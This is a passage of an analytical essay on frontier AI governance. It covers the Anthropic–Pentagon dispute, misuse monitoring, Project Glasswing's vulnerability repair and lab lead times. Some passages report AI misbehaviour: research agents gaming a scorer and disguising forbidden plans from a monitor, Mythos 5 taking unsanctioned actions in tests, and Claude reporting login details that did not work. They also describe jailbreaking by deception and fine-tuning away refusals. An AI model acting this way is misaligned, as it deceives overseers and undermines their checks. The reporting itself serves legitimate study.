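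The best-known misuse found by monitoring is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The company noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code, its coding agent, in mid-September. Over the next ten days, it worked out the scale of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and alerted the authorities and the affected organisations. Anthropic concluded with high confidence that the group behind the campaign worked for the Chinese state. The group used Claude against about 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them.

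Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The operators had misled Claude about who they were and why they wanted the work done, so its refusal training didn't stop them. Claude also unintentionally hindered them, sometimes by claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work.

Monitoring therefore ended this campaign but came too late to prevent the break-ins. Outsiders also cannot verify much of the story, and some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for other companies to check whether the same group had attacked them.

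Other cases involve ordinary crime. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and threaten to publish it, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported disrupting more than 40 networks since early 2024 for breaking its rules, but nobody knows how many other cases the two companies missed.

Deciding when to report a user to the police can be difficult for a developer. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a Canadian user over messages about violence. It considered reporting the user, but decided the messages did not show a credible and imminent threat. In February 2026 that person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then changed its rules and said it would have reported the account under the new ones. With a lower threshold, a company will catch more real threats, but it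 will also send the police to more people who were writing fiction or venting, and its staff will read more private conversations.

### The Pentagon's demand

Every control described so far depends on the developer having more power than its customer, but no developer has more power than the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year defence agreement worth up to $200 million. Many of Anthropic's safeguards did not apply to this work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes how Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, differed from the commercial version.

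| Control | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov on military systems |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Full set of restrictions | Fewer restrictions; allows foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations |
| Monitoring | Detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes step in | Records risk scores that Anthropic can't see, and can't step in |
| After misuse | Anthropic can close the account | Anthropic can't view the prompts, change the model or shut it down |

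The policy forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks people without human control. But Anthropic had no technical way to enforce it and couldn't see how the department was using Claude.

In autumn 2025, while negotiating to put Claude on a new military platform, the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

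On 24 February 2026, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. These threats are hard to reconcile because together they implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

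Anthropic refused. At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it six months to do so. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even if the work had nothing to do with defence. He designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The next day, his under secretary, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei new contract language and told him the two sides were "very close".

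### Two courts, two answers

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had denied the company a fair chance to respond. She also found that the law behind this designation required a risk of deliberate sabotage, and that the government had no evidence of such a risk from Anthropic. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

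Lin did not decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise, and she left the department free to buy AI from somebody else.

The other case went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, because it didn't want to manage the military's choice of AI suppliers during a war. On 25 September, it upheld the designation two to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that this second law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority saw no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse work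 the military needed.

Part of the evidence was Claude's refusal to answer researchers at another agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Lin had given little weight to the CDC's trouble with Claude, because the agency used the commercial version and nothing suggested that Anthropic had handled the problem badly. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the second law also required malicious intent. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

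Under the appeals court's reasoning, a developer that adopts a more effective safeguard also gives the government a better reason to exclude it. A limit that exists only in a contract does little to stop a customer the developer can't monitor. Training the model to refuse would work much better, but it would also strengthen the government's argument that the model might fail in the middle of an operation.

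The rulings are compatible. The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but it can't make contractors cut all ties with Anthropic. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take it because that court had reversed several similar rulings since 2018.

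The Pentagon hasn't softened its position in public. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. The court record shows a narrower disagreement, since Anthropic had been willing to give up all but two of its limits.

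Refusing has not ruined Anthropic. The company told Lin that it could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue if the government's measures took full effect, but investors still valued it at almost $2 trillion when it went public. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts might not have survived long enough to win in court.

### What the other developers agreed to

Hegseth had told Anthropic, correctly, that he had many other suppliers to choose from. During the dispute the Pentagon signed agreements with Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, which relays BBC reporting. According to press reports in February, xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard.

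OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. As stated, these limits cover both uses Anthropic refused and add a third.

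How much a contract limits use depends on its wording, however. The contract language that OpenAI published in February allowed all lawful purposes, and barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy required human control. This is a weaker limit than a flat ban, because the department can change its own policy. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his company's customer. OpenAI later revised the surveillance terms. Outsiders can't tell how either company's limits would work in practice, because the important uses are classified.

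Some people at those rival companies sided with Anthropic, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it in the appeals court.

### Do refused users simply go elsewhere?

In October, Shyam Sankar, the technology chief of the defence software company Palantir, said the military had already replaced Anthropic's Claude with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Palantir runs the military's Maven system, which had included Claude, so Sankar had a reason to make the change sound easy.

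According to the BBC's sources, the Pentagon missed its own deadline at the end of August, and staff were still using Claude for research and intelligence in the week before the department confirmed that it had stopped. The sources said Claude had also supported operations against Iran, which the United States attacked the day after Hegseth's order. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that AI systems could be hard to remove once an organisation had built them into its work.

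Refusing a customer can delay a use even when it can't prevent it. The better the customer's alternatives, the shorter the delay. This is the strongest argument for Karnofsky's interest in a leader, because the only company with a dangerous ability can withhold it from everyone, at least until a rival catches up. It can also release the system only to selected defenders, as Anthropic did at first with Claude Mythos Preview.

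Developers have much less control over how people use open-weight models. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't check their identity, watch what they do or ban them. Users can also train the model further to remove its refusals. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* that they had done this to a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

Developers can make safeguards harder to remove by keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 paper, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered out material relevant to biological weapons before training a model. The model did about as well as before on other subjects, and it still lacked much of the knowledge after they trained it on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of the missing kind of text. But it could use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so someone with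 the right documents could get around the filtering. The method is also better suited to biology than to hacking, which relies heavily on general programming skill.

Karnofsky was sceptical of releasing powerful models openly for this reason. He thought it would make safety standards harder to enforce, and that AI might eventually become more dangerous than nuclear weapons, when giving everybody access would be a mistake. Open release also has real benefits. After the July break-in, Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model because the commercial ones refused to help, and a government can't cut people off from a model they already have. For now, the controls on a leading company's model protect only against uses that are beyond the best open-weight model. That protection could be large or very small, depending on how far behind the open models are.

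### Who should decide?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military decisions, and there is a serious argument behind the accusation. Voters choose a government, and Congress and the courts limit what it may do, but nobody elected Amodei. An army also has to know that its equipment will work. Katsas added that, in practice, models change so fast that settling what today's model will do doesn't settle what the next one will do.

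Anthropic replied that it accepted the government's authority over military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. It was declining to sell its product for two purposes, which suppliers are normally free to do, and it had tested Claude enough to know where it might fail. The government would reply that a supplier who wants to be consulted during an operation is doing more than declining a sale. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders had told him the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to its limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

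Anthropic has the better argument as long as the customer can go elsewhere. The Pentagon lost some time and convenience, but it remained free to do anything the law allowed. The argument would be much weaker for a dominant developer. If no other company could offer a comparable system, the developer's usage policy would in effect determine what armies, businesses and private citizens could do, and they could neither vote on it nor appeal it.

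A law would be a better way to settle the two disputed uses. "All lawful uses" protects people only as well as the law does, and Amodei complained that surveillance law had fallen behind the technology. OpenAI says companies should inform such decisions rather than make them alone, and it supports legislation on the riskiest military uses. If Congress limited surveillance and autonomous weapons, the limits would bind the Pentagon whichever company's model it used, and a supplier would no longer have to risk its business to defend those limits.

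## Can a leader use its systems to make everyone safer?

Refusing dangerous customers works only until somebody else builds a comparable system. Until then, a leader can deploy its own systems defensively. If the leader's model can break into most software, the leader can help the owners of that software repair it before a careless or hostile group has such a model. Karnofsky hoped that once safe AI systems had found and patched most security holes, an equally powerful dangerous system would have trouble finding one to exploit.

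Software security is the main test of this idea so far. A model that can find flaws for the software's owner can also find them for an attacker, so the defender's only advantage is using the model first.

### Who got Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and launched Project Glasswing the same day. It considered the model too dangerous for general release, so it gave access only to a group of launch partners and, according to Anthropic, more than 40 other organisations. Cisco and Cloudflare were among those given access. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) was too. The NSA protects American government networks but also spies on foreign ones.

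Anthropic soon wanted to add about 70 companies, and in late April the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives two reasons. Officials feared misuse, and they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the government's use of Mythos. The first worry was reasonable because members of a private online forum had gained unauthorised access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. Anthropic rejected the second, telling Axios that "Compute is not a constraint" (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Outsiders can't check who was right. But if the government wanted to keep Mythos fast for itself, it was putting its own convenience ahead of repairs to software that everyone uses.

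The objection delayed the expansion only briefly. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. For most of these organisations, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*). Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Amazon executives and NSA reviewers had raised concerns about possible jailbreaks. The government lifted the order on 30 June. The order hadn't covered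 Mythos Preview, so the Glasswing partners could keep using that model, but it showed how quickly defenders can lose a tool they depend on.

### What happened to the flaws

On 22 May, Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare had found 2,000 flaws, including 400 of that severity. Mozilla had fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Outsiders can't check the overall total, because Anthropic withholds most details until people have had time to install the fixes.

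Companies with paid engineers can repair their own code quickly. Birchtree's *AI thinks different* quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Open-source software is harder to repair, because much of it depends on volunteer maintainers. Anthropic has scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and publishes the results on a dashboard. The table compares the May figures with those Anthropic (2026) gave in November. Some of the May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a mailing-list post that copied them.

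| Open-source flaws | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. Anthropic had not reported most of the possible flaws. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009 as real, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of those to maintainers. It sent maintainers another 3,225 reports without an outside check, sometimes at their request.

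Anthropic said in May that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average. That average can't include flaws that nobody has patched yet, so it may make patching look faster than it is. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

### What outsiders found

Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws, has followed the project since April. His November analysis, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, compared with 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. The ledger may be out of date, since Garrity found 442 CVEs (entries in the standard public list of software flaws) that he could credit to Anthropic.

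Claude also seems to overrate the severity of its findings. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared severity ratings for flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service did not describe security flaws. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had not yet assessed the other nine.

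Some of Garrity's criticisms are too harsh. He compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 possible flaws, although maintainers can't fix flaws nobody has told them about. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that matches another of Anthropic's own findings, so the jump in duplicates from 2 to 1,670 doesn't show that other people were finding the same flaws first, as he infers. Attackers have used only two of the 442 CVEs, but this is weak evidence for his argument that the danger isn't accumulating, since a successful repair programme would also leave attackers with few flaws to use.

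The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and criticised Anthropic for asking people to trust figures it wouldn't explain. If he is right about Mythos, Anthropic never had much of a head start.

### The race between repair and spread

Suppose defenders know about *N* flaws, maintainers patch a share *p* of the remaining ones each month, and attackers become able to find them after *m* months. By then, *N*(1 − *p*)^*m* flaws are still unpatched.

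The dashboard gives a rough value for *p*. Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers patched 532 flaws, or about 99 a month. An average of roughly 3,000 flaws were waiting to be patched, so maintainers cleared about 3.3% of the backlog each month. In June, Anthropic expected many other AI companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, which gives an estimate of *m*.

If maintainers patched 3.3% of the remaining flaws each month, 82% would still be open after 6 months and 67% after 12. To get down to 10%, they would have to patch about 32% a month over 6 months or 17.5% a month over 12, five to ten times their actual rate.

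The real position could be worse than this calculation suggests, because it assumes that nobody reports new flaws and that users install patches immediately. New reports arrived more than six times as fast as patches, and many users take months to update. But the calculation also assumes that attackers find every old flaw, which they won't, and maintainers start with the most dangerous ones. By May they had patched 75 of the 530 flaws that Anthropic counted as high or critical (14%), compared with roughly 2% of the rest.

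The 6 to 12 months may also be the wrong deadline. OpenAI's agents were finding new ways into real systems by July, only three months after Glasswing began, but OpenAI restricts who can use its models that way. The date when a developer releases such a model without effective safeguards, or with open weights, matters more for defenders, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

Defenders could also make repairs that don't depend on finding each flaw. If strangers can't reach a piece of code, they can't exploit its flaws, including those nobody has found. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* describes how Anthropic used Claude to look for exposed code in 25 open-source projects. In OpenSSH, which people use to log in to computers remotely, strangers could reach 4,500 lines of code for an experimental feature even though it was off by default. OpenSSH's maintainers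 released a version that put about 20% of its code out of strangers' reach. One change like this could do more than hundreds of separate patches, though some code has to stay reachable for a program to work.

### Daybreak and Astra

OpenAI's programme for defenders, Daybreak, relies on the same head start. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), published on 10 August, OpenAI argued that defenders had little time left before attackers used AI on a large scale. It introduced two levels of access:

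- Daybreak Blue is for most defenders. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* lists finding flaws, studying malicious software and checking patches among its uses. Customers get general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for defensive work.
- Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security research. The newest, GPT-5.6-Cyber, can find unknown flaws and combine several into a working attack, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

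Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) notes that many defenders had found that the leading models refused too much of their work. Hugging Face had the same trouble when it tried to investigate the July attack. Under Daybreak, OpenAI checks who the defender is and then relaxes the model's restrictions.

OpenAI announced the expansion three days after warning that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It later said it planned to use Daybreak to widen access to Astra's restricted cyber abilities. Starting with a small group of testers is cautious, but a small group can repair only a small part of the world's software.

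Another OpenAI project, Patch the Planet, deals more directly with the shortage of maintainers. When TestingCatalog described it, more than 30 open-source projects, including curl and Python, had agreed to join. Engineers from the security company Trail of Bits check each finding, remove duplicates, reassess the severity and write a patch before the maintainers see the work. This should waste much less of a maintainer's time than an unchecked report, but it needs skilled people for every project, so it will be hard to extend to thousands of projects.

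### Using AI for safety research

A leader can also use its systems to make other AI systems safer. Clymer's plan depends on this, because Magma eventually hands its remaining safety problems to automated researchers. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested a limited version of this approach at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

They chose ten kinds of failure. Five involve honesty or harmful behaviour: flattering users, deceiving them, hiding uncertainty, making unsupported claims and seeking power. The others are giving in to jailbreaks, obeying instructions hidden in documents, social bias, leaking private information, and exploiting a badly stated goal instead of doing what the user wants.

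Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, wrote a training method, and used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agent tried again. The score on each test is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieves:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

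A method that raises a model from 60% to 80% therefore scores 0.5. The agents had to improve three to five tests at once, and Chen and colleagues combined the scores with a geometric mean, which is zero if even one score doesn't improve. This discouraged methods that raised only one score. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities failed automatically.

For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

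For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. For each failure, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the hardware for training, while the people were paid $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, for two reasons. The people submitted their ideas without seeing any results, so they couldn't refine them, while the agents could learn from every attempt. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 scores, and the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. If all 150 methods were equally good and the random error had a standard deviation of three points (an invented figure), the highest score would be about eight points too high. The result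 is stronger evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply than that their ideas are better than people's.

In a second experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for a stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't had most of its safety training. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, close to the released model's 72%. This matters for Clymer's plan, which requires each generation of trusted systems to help align a more capable one. However, the training and the final score used the same kind of audit, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training.

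A monitor caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Usually an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score, but in eight cases it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. None of the 39 attempts produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success. They warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined agent might tamper with the scoring.

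The agents also had good tests to work with, which the hardest safety problems lack. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) argues that AI-run research could contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, even if no system is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then be confident in an unsafe system. This is a strong objection to handing over all safety research, but a much weaker one to using agents on problems with reliable tests. Any handover also needs to happen while the developer has enough of its lead left for people to check the work.

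### Who gets protected?

Selective access favours some defenders over others. Anthropic chose organisations that many others depend on, which is a sensible way to protect the most people when access is limited. Anyone who installs a repaired version of Firefox benefits, whether or not their country has a Glasswing partner. But repairs to shared software won't fix badly configured computers at a small hospital, which needs help with its own network.

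Governments can narrow access further. Before fully lifting the June order, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. Hospitals and power companies in allied countries had to wait, and those in unfriendly countries may never get access. The NSA also uses Mythos, so a foreign government could reasonably wonder whether it is used only for defence.

Companies can reach more defenders by putting a model inside a security product, so that customers get the model's findings but can't use the model freely. OpenAI does this through security companies, as *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) explains. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 through its own scanning product, Claude Security. This helps smaller organisations that can afford the product, but it doesn't help defenders in countries the companies won't serve.

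### Can finding flaws make things worse?

Attackers might find the same flaws on their own, but a long list of unrepaired flaws is valuable to a thief, and the list grows whenever a company finds flaws faster than others can fix them. The industry also usually publishes a flaw 90 days after its discovery, even if nobody has repaired it. Patches carry some risk too, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack people who haven't updated.

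Finding flaws faster therefore helps mainly when someone is ready to fix them. A company can usually arrange that for its own code, but when it scans other people's code, it should report only as many flaws as maintainers can handle, starting with the worst, and pay for help with the rest. Anthropic has offered open-source defenders $35 million in Claude credits, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, but had made only $4 million in direct donations through Glasswing. Credits can help maintainers write patches, but they don't pay anyone to review them.

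The defending model can also be dangerous. Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's tests, so anyone using such a model for defence needs to restrict what it can access.

### When is a release really defensive?

Almost any release can look defensive if the company expects attackers to have the same ability soon. The argument is also self-reinforcing, because each developer's progress gives the others another reason to hurry. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release of Mythos-level abilities. By 12 June, its customers were using Fable 5. These facts are consistent if Fable 5 was less capable at hacking or the safeguards had improved very quickly, but the argument that defenders need the model would have sounded just as convincing if neither was true.

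A company could make the claim easier to test by saying in advance how many flaws must be repaired before it releases a model more widely. For example, it could promise to wait until maintainers had patched 80% of the serious flaws it had reported. At the overall rate of 3.3% a month, that would take about four years, far longer than any lead a developer is likely to have. A company that made this promise would have to pay for much faster repairs or keep the model restricted.

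## Can a company stay careful and stay in front?

A developer has time to wait for other people to make repairs only if it is ahead. In late 2026, three companies were close together at the front, and none stayed in first place for long.

### How far ahead is the leader?

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its statistical model gives each AI system an ability *C* and each benchmark a difficulty *D*. It predicts that the system will score 1 / (1 + *e*^(−α(*C* − *D*))), where α measures how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A system whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The model lets Epoch compare systems that were tested on different benchmarks.

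OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the leading model had changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, and the median model had led for about seven weeks. Of the later models, OpenAI's o1 led longest, at just over three months. Companies can lead for longer than these figures suggest, because they sometimes overtake their own models. One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* (2026) counts twenty leading models since GPT-4, all from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

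The best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, compared with about 8 a year before then, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. At that rate, a lead of *G* points equals about 52 × *G*/15 weeks.

| Comparison | Gap | Gap in time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra over Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 2 points | About 7 weeks at 15 points a year |
| Claude Fable 5.2 over GPT-6 Astra, 9 November 2026 | 5 points | About 17 weeks at 15 points a year |
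| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, late November 2026 | None | None |
| Best closed model over best open-weight model, average since January 2026 | 8 points | 4 months, as Epoch measures it |
| Best American model over best Chinese model, average since 2023 | Varies | 7 months, as Epoch measures it |

The November figures show how misleading this conversion can be. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that it had set a record of 174, against 169 for GPT-6 Astra. On past trends, OpenAI would have needed about four months to catch up. It released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz reported in *AI #195* that the new model matched Fable. OpenAI must have had it nearly ready when Fable came out. The index covers only released models, so it can't show how close a rival's unreleased ones are.

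Which model leads also depends on the test. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that in September, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall to Fable 5.1's 164, but Fable led in software engineering, 167 to 164. Epoch has since raised Astra's score and changed its method. It now gives Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5.

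A rival index has a clearer leader. Fable 5.2 scores 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, three points above GPT-6.2 Astra, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60. But Fable leads only at its maximum setting, and one setting lower it ties with Astra (Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*). Leading an index also doesn't mean a system can replace people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reported that when Epoch tried both models on its own work, neither met its standard for an employee.

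Leads may also be getting shorter. METR spent several months inside Anthropic investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR estimates capabilities are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up. If the rate has risen from 15 points a year to 30, a five-point lead now equals about nine weeks of progress.

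The blogger nostalgebraist doubts this explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of short posts. OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's rate didn't double until late 2025, so Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit later.

Anthropic's lead could grow under either explanation, but at different speeds. If Anthropic has merely moved to a faster steady pace, its lead could grow slowly. A company that improved by 20 points a year while its rival improved by 15 would gain five points in a year, or four months of progress at the rival's pace. If AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress, each better model helps build the next, and a small lead could grow much faster. But OpenAI closed the gap in November, so neither kind of growth has happened yet.

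### The models behind the leaders

Open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones from January 2026, according to Epoch AI, so a leading company's restrictions on customers can keep a new ability out of general use for roughly that long. In Epoch's offline tests, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 broke into all six recent versions of Firefox it attacked, without human help and for about $1,000 each. It worked from published fixes that hadn't reached users yet, which is easier than finding an unknown flaw, and Epoch couldn't repeat the result with Chrome.

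A leading American company that stopped alone could lose its place to an American rival in weeks, but China is further behind. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four. About 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, which may help keep the gap open. A law that slowed all American developers together could therefore use several months of the lead without letting China pass them.

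### What can a company do in seven weeks?

A company with a seven-week lead can do a lot of testing. OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical in cybersecurity 25 days after announcing that it might be. Apollo had only three days with the model, so even two extra weeks would have helped it greatly. Automated researchers can also work quickly, since the agents in Anthropic's experiment spent at most 48 hours on each kind of failure.

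Seven weeks is too short for most things that depend on other people. The laboratory trial with novices ran for eight weeks, and its results took months more. Investigating a contested merger can take a year. At the rate maintainers have been patching the flaws Anthropic reports, they would need more than five years to clear 90% of them. A new law would probably take longer than seven weeks too. A short lead therefore suits the proposals on Karnofsky's list that a company can carry out with its own staff and computers, while buying rivals and building a monitoring regime need many months.

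It is harder to say how long a lead alignment research needs. Shulman thought even three extra months could matter, and Karnofsky hoped for a lead of several months in which AI systems would do huge amounts of safety work. No company's lead on the index has lasted that long recently, except nominally.

A company also can't use the same lead twice. If its rivals keep working, each week of a complete stop shortens its lead by about a week, so a six-week stop would use up nearly all of a seven-week lead. It makes sense to save the lead for when AI systems are both dangerous and able to help with safety research, but until then, a company saving its lead looks just like one that never intends to use it.

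### The promise Anthropic dropped

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, each with the safeguards that a model of a given capability would need. Anthropic promised to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't keep up with these requirements, regardless of what its rivals did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text. The policy defined the early levels in detail but left most of the later ones to be defined when Anthropic knew more.

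Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without that promise. For each danger, it now has one list of safeguards the company plans to adopt regardless of its rivals and another of safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt. The company admits that it "cannot commit to following" the industry list "unilaterally".

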